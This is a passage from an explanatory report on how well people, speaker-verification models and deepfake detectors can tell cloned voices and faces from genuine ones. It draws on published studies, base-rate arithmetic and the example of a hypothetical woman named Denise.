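The models' scores also related differently to listeners' answers when the speech was synthetic. The researchers used the 900 genuine pairs to fit a line predicting how often listeners answered "same" at each similarity score, then applied it to 8,900 pairs that included a clone or a blend of two cloned voices. For all eleven models, listeners answered "same" less often than the line predicted when similarity scores were high. People seem to notice differences in synthetic voices that the scores don't fully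 reflect. However, most of these pairs contained blends, and one product made all the synthetic voices, so the effect may differ in size for other clones.

A model that matched human judgement perfectly would still protect a bank account poorly, because it would also reject many genuine recordings of the customer. It could at most add a warning to other checks, and it would miss the clones that people find convincing.

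### Whether a voice is unique

Companies and researchers often call a stored voice description a "voiceprint", as though it were a fingerprint. Wenger and colleagues also begin from the premise that the unique characteristics of each person's vocal tract create a distinct voice. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, five specialists in phonetics, forensic science and computing dispute this view. They accept that voices carry information about the speaker, but deny that the evidence supports a stable pattern unique to one person.

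In 1962 Lawrence Kersta promoted a method of identifying people by comparing spectrograms, which show how the energy in speech is spread over time and pitch. He reported that it was right 99.65% of the time. In a later study of 34,996 comparisons, examiners who had to decide in conditions closer to real casework made false identifications about 6% of the time and false exclusions about 13% of the time. Yang and colleagues see a parallel with modern software. They cite systems with equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% on a standard test, and warn that such figures may not hold for different recordings and speakers.

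Their main argument is that the same person's voice varies. Stress, illness, tiredness, age, noise and the person being spoken to all change it. In Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, her vowels changed substantially between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap, so a single recording of Denise is one sample from a range that other people may partly share.

Embeddings don't remove this variability. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which embeddings still contained information about the words, the length of the recording and the channel. An earlier method tried to represent the speaker and the channel with separate sets of numbers, but the channel numbers still helped to identify the speaker. Verifiers make more errors when a customer enrols in a normal voice and later shouts or whispers, and their scores change as the speaker ages between recordings.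 Some people have also remained hard to recognise through several generations of software, which doesn't show in an average error rate.

Some researchers defend the opposing view. Yang and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Singh and Raj, *Human Voice is Unique*, which proposes a statistical method for estimating how likely two people are to have the same voice. Engineers can also answer that a bank only needs few enough errors among the people likely to call, even if voices aren't unique. Good verifiers achieve this in many tests. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* largely accepts this argument, provided the claim is limited to the test conditions.

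Even if no two people had the same voice, a good copy of Denise's would still score as hers, so likeness alone doesn't show who spoke. Forensic examiners measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose that a similarity of about 0.89 occurs in 30% of Denise's genuine calls, 0.3% of calls from strangers and 25% of calls from clones. The ratio for Denise against a stranger is 30 / 0.3, or 100, which is useful evidence. For Denise against a clone it is 30 / 25, or 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

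Forensic practice has moved only partly in this direction. European guidelines for forensic laboratories now recommend likelihood ratios, and some Chinese researchers have developed similar methods. But in the 2016 results of an INTERPOL survey of police agencies in 69 countries, spectrogram-based methods were still the most common in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America. In a later survey of 39 examiners, 41.2% used automatic speaker recognition, and all of those combined it with human analysis. American federal law still gives a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data.

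### Twenty seconds and a marriage

The bank gets very little of Denise's speech at enrolment. In Wenger's tests, Azure used 20 seconds per speaker, Resemblyzer used about 30, and WeChat used repetitions of one eight-digit number. The couples Kanber and colleagues studied talked to each other for about 35 hours a week. If each did half the talking, a partner would hear around 455 hours of the other's speech in six months, about 80,000 times as much as Azure used.

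The partner's hours of listening are also far more varied. A customer who enrols with 20 seconds of calm speech in one phone call provides a sample of one mood, one microphone and one state of health, while Denise's husband has heard her laugh, shout and mumble.

The software can match people well despite having little of their speech, because it draws on patterns from many other voices. All six purpose-built models in VIPBench were trained on VoxCeleb, whose two parts together contain more than a million recordings of over 7,000 people. From these, a model can learn how recordings of one person usually differ, and apply that to a new customer. The reference recordings in VIPBench averaged about 12 seconds, yet the best models made errors on under 2% of genuine pairs.

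The best speaker verification models judge identity far better than human strangers do, yet they accept more clones. This counts against the idea that clones succeed because the listener doesn't know the voice. A longer and more varied enrolment would help the bank recognise Denise when she is hoarse or upset. It wouldn't by itself keep out a clone, because a good one also falls within the range of voices the bank would then accept as hers.

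A text-independent verifier also scores the sound of a call regardless of what the caller says. It would therefore check the clip in which Denise confesses to theft the same way as a request for her balance, even though the confession might alert her husband.

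## Whether detection software can take the place of familiarity

The strangers who hear the clip on the town page have never met Denise, but they could use software to check it. Most detectors are general and look for signs of synthesis regardless of whom a recording shows. A person-specific detector compares the recording with genuine recordings of the person it supposedly shows, which makes it the closest software substitute for knowing that person.

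### What general detectors learn

Developers train a neural network on a large collection of recordings labelled as genuine or synthetic. The network turns each recording into numbers and is adjusted until it gives the synthetic ones higher scores. Sarah Barrington, who led the experiments with 220 cloned voices, explains in NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* that the useful differences are often small details of frequency and noise that people can't hear.

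Some of these traces plausibly arise because developers train speech generators to make the smallest average error, which tends to pull their output towards an average voice, according to Sun and colleagues. The generators may also lose a regional accent on rare words. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024) describes a detector that uses only breaths. NPR reports that the security company Pindrop works out what kind of vocal tract could have produced a sound, and once caught a fraudster because the voice would have required a seven-foot neck.

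A network can also learn patterns unrelated to synthesis. If one group of people recorded most of the genuine clips in a collection, and other people's voices appear mostly in the fakes, the network can score well by recognising the people. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, argue that this is one reason a detector with an error rate below 1% on one collection can make twenty times as many errors on another. They found that a detector's score depended on speaker identity 29 to 52 times as much for clips it got wrong as for clips it got right. Detectors can also rely on silence. Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, warn that silences in one popular collection may have made some detectors look better than they are.

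None of these collections includes Denise's voice, so a detector that has partly learned to recognise speakers may misclassify her genuine voice as synthetic because it resembles somebody else's.

### New generators and phone lines

A new generator may not leave the traces that detection software looks for. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen generation methods the hardest problem in the field, and says they are hard to detect even when they produce poor speech. Software trained to find other faults can therefore miss a crude clone that most people would notice.

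Phone lines make the problem worse. An ordinary line cuts off high frequencies, and compression discards the fine detail that contains many traces of synthesis. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares AASIST, a widely used neural detector, with a much simpler program that uses four measurements of the vocal tract's lowest resonance. The table gives their equal error rates.

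| Test | AASIST | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Unseen kinds of fake, uncompressed | 23.7% | 21.6% |
| Unseen kinds of fake, worst channel for each program | 46.7% | 25.0% |

AASIST performed worst on the public telephone network, where it did little better than guessing. The simple program was a poor detector on every channel, but the phone line hardly affected it because it relies on a resonance of the vocal tract, which survives compression better than faint noise does.

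The amount of compression also affects accuracy. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's equal error rate on recordings collected from the internet was 8% without extra compression, 8% with mild compression and 25% with the heaviest. Developers can add compressed speech to the training material, but some detectors trained this way treated the marks of compression as signs of a fake. Such a detector may wrongly flag genuine voice messages, nearly all of which are compressed.

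Conferencing apps also suppress background noise and may alter speech in other unknown ways. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RTCFake* by sending speech through Zoom and several other services. They collected about 600 hours of the transmitted speech for training and testing detectors.

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that developers can't collect enough data to make detectors generalize, because conditions multiply. With 20 generators, ten compression formats, ten kinds of microphone and five kinds of background noise, developers would have to cover 10,000 combinations, and each new generator would add another 500. An attacker needs only one combination that they missed. Berisha and colleagues also found that newer generators no longer leave some of the traces detectors rely on, and that conversational speech was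 the hardest kind to protect. They recommend using detectors only as one signal among several for important decisions.

### Results on material from circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest difference between laboratory and field results. The researchers collected videos, sound recordings and pictures that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024, either on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking site. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

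Researchers tested nine openly available detectors and measured each one's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven providers.

| Material | Open detectors, AUC on their original tests | Same detectors, AUC on circulated material | Best commercial model, accuracy on circulated material |
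|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 82% |

Detection software can have an extreme response bias too. One of the open audio detectors labelled every clip a fake. The best commercial image model leaned towards calling pictures real. It missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the pictures it flagged were fake.

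People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so these figures may understate how well detection software handles ordinary fakes. The audio figure may overstate how well commercial products perform. When the researchers could not trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear something wrong with it and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Fakes that those detectors missed therefore tended to be left out of the test.

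The open detectors improved greatly after further training on part of the new collection. The best then reached 86% accuracy on audio and 75% on video, close to the commercial models. Even so, background music, which takes no technical skill to add, reduced the audio detectors' accuracy by 18 percentage points, mostly because they missed more fakes. Other background noise reduced it by 8 points, and languages other than English by 7.

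Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be at least 90% accurate. They base this on how often their own analysts agreed, but analysts can agree and still be wrong. The analysts could also look for the original source of a recording, whereas the software had only the file.

Later research has partly closed the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, adjusted the training of one of the image detectors and raised its accuracy on the same pictures from 63% to 81%, almost as high as the best commercial model's. Its earlier poor result was therefore partly due to tuning. Detectors still do badly in other tests. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an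 AUC above 0.6. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes that found a similar gap between advertised and actual performance.

In the voice game that Müller and Choong ran, their own detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, and to about 85% on those from diffusion models, another recent design. The clips came from public collections, and the researchers had trained the detector partly on public data, so newly made clones may be harder for it to detect.

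### Still pictures and moving faces

Psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Florida gave people and software the same faces to judge. According to the university's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the best program identified up to 97% of still pictures correctly, while the thousands of participants did no better than chance. With videos, the programs performed at chance, but people were right about two-thirds of the time.

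Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggests that videos give people more cues, such as timing and changes of expression. People who scored higher on analytical thinking did better with videos, and those in a good mood did worse, perhaps because they were more trusting.

The reversal probably depends on which programs and videos the researchers chose. In Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues' *MOTIF* (2026), the general video detector LipForensics had an average AUC of 0.95 on four collections of clean video, far above chance. Its AUC fell to 0.70 after heavy compression like that used by video-sharing sites. Likewise, the 97% for still pictures came from controlled material, and the best commercial model in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* reached only 82% on pictures already in circulation.

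If somebody posts a still picture of Denise, a stranger's opinion on whether it is real is of very little use, but a good detection program may be of some use. If it's a video, a careful stranger may be as useful as many of the programs.

### Detectors for one person

A general detector treats all speakers alike, but Yang and colleagues report that the acoustic differences between genuine and cloned speech vary from speaker to speaker. A detector that has genuine recordings of Denise could look for the differences that mark clones of her voice.

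Researchers first built person-specific detectors for public figures. A 2019 project on protecting world leaders, which Affatato and colleagues cite, described how a person moves while speaking. Some of these detectors must be trained on a lot of footage of one person and work only for that person. Newer ones learn from thousands of other people how to describe a face or voice, and need only some genuine recordings of the person to be protected.

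The simplest way for software to check a recording against a person's known voice is speaker verification, which compares embeddings (numerical descriptions of a voice). *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) compared each suspect recording with a set of genuine ones and labelled it a fake if the similarity was too low. One version of the method compared the suspect recording with the average of the genuine embeddings, and another compared it with every genuine recording and kept the closest match. The average worked better for uniform recordings, and the closest match worked better for varied ones from the internet. The closest-match version accepts a recording that resembles even one genuine recording, much as people accept a friend's hoarse voice because they have heard it before.

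On fakes of celebrities and politicians taken from the internet, the best verification system had an equal error rate of 15%, compared with 33% for the best of three general detectors. On the collection the general detectors were built for, the best general detector had a rate of 1%, compared with 7% for the best verification system.

But verification software accepts most good clones (see the previous section). Pianese's method worked on fakes from 2022 or earlier, many of which probably weren't very close copies, so it is unlikely to do as well now.

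More recent systems look for smaller differences by splitting speech into phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. Salvi and colleagues store many examples of how a person says each phoneme. Their program measures the distance between each phoneme in a suspect clip and the most similar stored example, then averages these distances. An analyst can also see which sounds were unusual. In a clone of Donald Trump's voice, for example, the "ee" in "be" was among the sounds furthest from his genuine speech. The results were modest, with equal error rates between 18% and 27% on four collections, but background noise affected the method much less than it affected a comparison of whole recordings.

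*Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a more accurate system. It builds a statistical model of each phoneme that allows for several pronunciations, and gives more weight to the sounds the speaker makes most consistently. It also compares the voice as a whole. Its equal error rate was 11.4% for Chinese and 7.2% for English-speaking public figures. Nine general detectors did far worse on the same clips, with rates between 40% and 69%.

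That comparison exaggerates the value of the personal profile, because the system also uses a speech model that developers had already trained to detect fakes. By itself, this model had equal error rates of 21.1% and 14.0%. Adding the personal profiles still cut these rates roughly in half, so the clones differed from the real speakers in ways that a record of each speaker's habits could reveal. Denise's husband has such a record in his memory, but the experiment can't show whether he would hear the same differences.

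### Faces that move the wrong way

MOTIF applies the idea to video. It fits a three-dimensional model of a face to each frame and uses 150 numbers to describe the shape of the face, its expression and the position of the head. A neural network turns each three-second stretch of these numbers into an embedding, and a second network does the same for the movement of the lips. The program then compares the embeddings with those from genuine videos of the person. It gives more weight to features that vary little from one genuine video to another, and so allows for within-person variability, as people do with faces they know.

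The table shows the average AUC on four collections, before and after heavy compression. ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics are earlier person-specific detectors.

| Detector | Kind | Clean video | Compressed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | General | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| MOTIF | Person-specific | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| POI-Forensics | Person-specific | 0.76 | 0.75 |

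LipForensics did best on clean video but fell behind all three person-specific detectors when compression destroyed the faint traces of synthesis that it relies on. The shape and movement of a face remain visible in a poor copy. (POI-Forensics normally analyses sound and picture together, but Affatato and colleagues tested only its video half, so the full program might do better.)

MOTIF's weakness is lip-syncing, in which someone changes only the mouth in a genuine video to match new words. On one collection of such fakes, its AUC was 0.64 for clean video. A lip-synced fake made from a video of Denise at the school fair would keep her real face and head movements, so checking whether the person is Denise would reveal little.

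### Whether Denise has enough recordings

According to NPR, Barrington thought special detectors could work for world leaders such as President Biden, whose voices are well documented, but not for lesser-known people. At least some systems now need less material.

| System | Genuine material for each person | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pianese and colleagues, one test | 10 recordings | 11% for the best version |
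| Pianese and colleagues, internet recordings | About 370 recordings on average | 15% for the best version |
| Salvi and colleagues | 100 recordings | 18–27% |
| *Profiling the Voice*, Chinese speakers | About 34 recordings on average, or four minutes | 11% |

The systems were tested on different fakes, so the table doesn't show that less material gives better results. In Pianese's test on internet recordings, more material helped. The version that used an average stopped improving after about 20 recordings, but the version that used the closest match kept improving up to the largest number tested. For faces, *CUPID* (2026) needs a small set of genuine videos, and *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) describes a detector that works from a few photographs.

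Denise's husband could easily have four minutes of her voice. If she has sent him 100 voice messages of ten seconds each, he has nearly 17 minutes. The kind of recordings he has is more likely to be a problem than the amount. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) warns that false alarms become much more likely if the genuine recordings are old or come from different acoustic conditions. Messages from a quiet kitchen may be a poor guide to how Denise sounds on a bus. Researchers have also tested most of these systems on public figures, such as politicians and celebrities, who have many hours of clear speech on record. A test with ordinary families and the recordings on their phones would show whether the systems work for private people.

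The strangers on the town page don't have those messages. They might find the school fair video, but they would need to know it is genuine. If the person attacking Denise posts several fake clips under her name and somebody uses them as the reference, the detector will accept the next fake.

Denise may not want anybody to store her voice for this purpose. Anyone who steals the recordings can use them to clone her voice, which takes only a few seconds of speech. Storing a numerical profile instead would reduce that risk, but a profile that can recognise Denise can also find her in other people's recordings. Keeping the profile on her husband's phone exposes her less than putting it in a company's database of millions of voices, but it also protects her less because only he can use it.

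### When an alarm is probably right

Suppose a detector catches 95% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. These figures are invented, and much better than most of the field results. Suppose also that one call in 10,000 uses a clone. A million calls then include 100 clones, of which the detector catches 95, and 999,900 genuine calls, of which it flags 19,998. Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms, or about 0.5%, are correct.

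Now suppose Denise's husband runs the detector on a message that already seems odd to him because she never sends voice messages about money. He thinks it is equally likely to be genuine or cloned. Of 100 such messages, 50 would be clones, and the detector would flag on average 47.5 of them and one of the 50 genuine messages. An alarm would now be right about 98% of the time.

An alarm from the same detector multiplies the odds of a clone by 95 / 2, or 47.5, whatever the odds were before. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 210, and even odds become 47.5 to 1.

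| Clones among the recordings checked | Alarms that are right | Clones among recordings that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 196,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 19,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 1 in 21 |

Constant screening would therefore be a nuisance. If the husband gets ten calls a day, then over about 1,000 days he will receive one cloned call and roughly 200 false alarms. He would probably have switched the detector off by then. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,500 while still catching 95% of clones. None of the detectors described here comes close to that in field conditions.

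Checking a suspect recording is a much better use, but the last column shows that some risk remains. If he starts with even odds and the detector raises no alarm, there's still about a 5% chance that the message is a clone. That may be too high if he is about to transfer the school's trip money.

The benefit also shrinks quickly as the detector gets worse. If fakes and real recordings are equally likely and both error rates are equal, the share of correct alarms is 100% minus the equal error rate. For AASIST that would be 98% at its original error rate, 76% on unseen kinds of fake, and 53% over the telephone network, which is little better than chance.

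How much the detector's alarm adds also depends on why the husband was suspicious. If the unusual request made him suspicious, the alarm is new evidence. If he was suspicious because the sound was distorted, the same distortion may have set off the detector, in which case he would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### Tests of products that people can buy

In 2024, NPR sent 84 short clips to three companies that sell voice detectors. About half came from radio stories by three of its reporters. The rest cloned the reporters' voices speaking the same words.

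Pindrop's product got just three clips wrong, but the company sells only to businesses. AI or Not, which individuals can use, got about half of the clips wrong and missed most of the clones. AI Voice Detector, which is also open to individuals, got 20 wrong. After NPR interviewed its chief executive, the company reclassified scores between 20% and 80% as inconclusive. Under the new rule, it got five clips wrong and gave no answer for 32, more than a third of the total. When it did give an answer, it was right about 90% of the time.

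The makers of AI or Not updated their detector after NPR told them which company's software had made the clones. The updated detector caught most of the clones but misjudged more of the genuine clips. Someone who receives a suspicious message can't provide that information, because only the sender knows which software was used.

NPR calls its experiment anecdotal. It covers only three speakers and one cloning product, and clones were less advanced at the time. The clips were also clean radio speech, which should have made the task easier than checking a phone call. Most of the companies had claimed to be more than 90% accurate. Barrington told NPR that it was "hugely misleading" to offer people an algorithm that simply answers yes or no.

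Anyone can also run a recording through several detectors and present only the result they like. Suppose Denise's employer wants to discredit her genuine recording of his threatening voicemail. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will flag the voicemail as fake, and he could then show the tribunal only that result.

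### Who can run a detector in time

The husband can upload a voice message to a checking service within a minute or two, but he must first suspect that the voice is a clone. A live call gives him less time, and he may have no recording to upload. NPR reported in 2024 that no high-tech tool flagged scam calls that imitated a loved one.

A phone maker is better placed, because its software could analyse a call as it happens and might keep the audio on the phone. The software could also build a profile of each regular contact from earlier calls, if those contacts agreed. But screening calls constantly would produce false alarms. The maker could reduce them by showing a warning only when a caller asks for money or a password. If one in 100 of those calls used a cloned voice, about a third of the warnings would be right at the invented error rates. That might be good enough, since the husband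 only has to hang up and ring Denise after a warning.

A platform could check the clip before anyone on the town page hears it. Early checking matters because the fake recording of the Pikesville principal reached most of its audience on the first day. But platforms handle so many posts that even a low rate of false alarms would affect many genuine recordings. Instead of deleting a post, the platform could label it or delay wider distribution while a person checks. When NPR wrote about detection, the big social media companies were concentrating on video, and YouTube had begun to require creators to label some AI-generated videos themselves, which someone trying to ruin Denise's reputation won't do.

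Courts have the most time and can order people to supply genuine recordings, but extra time does not guarantee a right answer. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. In a listening test without reference recordings, one examiner correctly identified all 16 genuine Czech sentences but only four of the 16 made with a commercial cloning product in 2024. The other correctly identified all 16 cloned sentences but judged 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. The examiners had marked nearly all their wrong answers as uncertain.

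The first examiner then studied 20 recordings with the usual forensic tools, including speaker-comparison software and a genuine recording of each speaker. The examiner knew that some might be synthetic, but still did not mention synthesis in the conclusions for two of the four recordings made entirely of commercially cloned speech. The software had given those two likelihood ratios of about 33 and 15 in favour of the same speaker, within the range of 3 to 388 for the genuine recordings.

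Recordings in which only one of four sentences was cloned were harder still to detect, and three of the four made with the commercial product passed as genuine. The comparison software gives one score for the whole recording, so three genuine sentences can raise the score enough for a cloned one to go undetected. Somebody could harm Denise by adding a single cloned sentence to a real voice message.

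Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report separately on who is speaking and on whether the speech is synthetic. They would allow a detector's score as evidence only after the laboratory has tested the detector on recordings with the same language, kind of phone line, compression and background noise as the one in the case. If the laboratory can't do this, they recommend that it report its finding on the recording's origin as inconclusive. A private person probably can't afford such tests, and an inconclusive report may not help her much if everyone at work has already heard the clip.

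### Combining people with software

Software and people can make up for each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. The evidence that they do is mixed. In the 2021 version of the voice game, described by Sun and colleagues, people and software tended to fail on the same kinds of fake. In another comparison, people were better than several detectors at recognising genuine speech, and noticed some robotic fakes that the software missed. The Florida results suggest that people's mistakes differ more from the software's when judging faces.

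Müller and Choong propose that software should handle the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to people. This makes sense for a platform, which can't pay staff to listen to every clip. It works less well if the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it may with a new generator, because nobody then checks the clip. The staff would also be strangers to most of the people in the recordings, so their judgement might add little for difficult clones.

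A relative can also contribute knowledge that a detector analysing only the audio can't use. The husband knows whether Denise sends voice messages, whether the school had a trip planned and whether she would ever talk about money that way. These facts affect how likely the message is to be genuine, before any software runs. He also has the genuine recordings that a person-specific detector needs, and he can phone Denise to check.

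His own judgment of the voice may add some evidence too. If he is as accurate as the trusting listener in the first table of invented scores, who caught 60% of clones and mistook 20% of genuine clips for clones, then his judging the voice to be a clone triples the odds that it is one (60 / 20 = 3). Combined with a detector alarm that multiplies the odds by 47.5, the factor is about 143, but only if his errors and the detector's are independent. They may not be, since a bad phone line could easily cause both to make errors.

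If the husband and the detector disagree, he can leave the money where it is until he has spoken to Denise, without having to decide whether to trust himself or the detector. This applies whether he is certain that it is Denise but the detector raises an alarm, or he doubts a message that the detector has passed.
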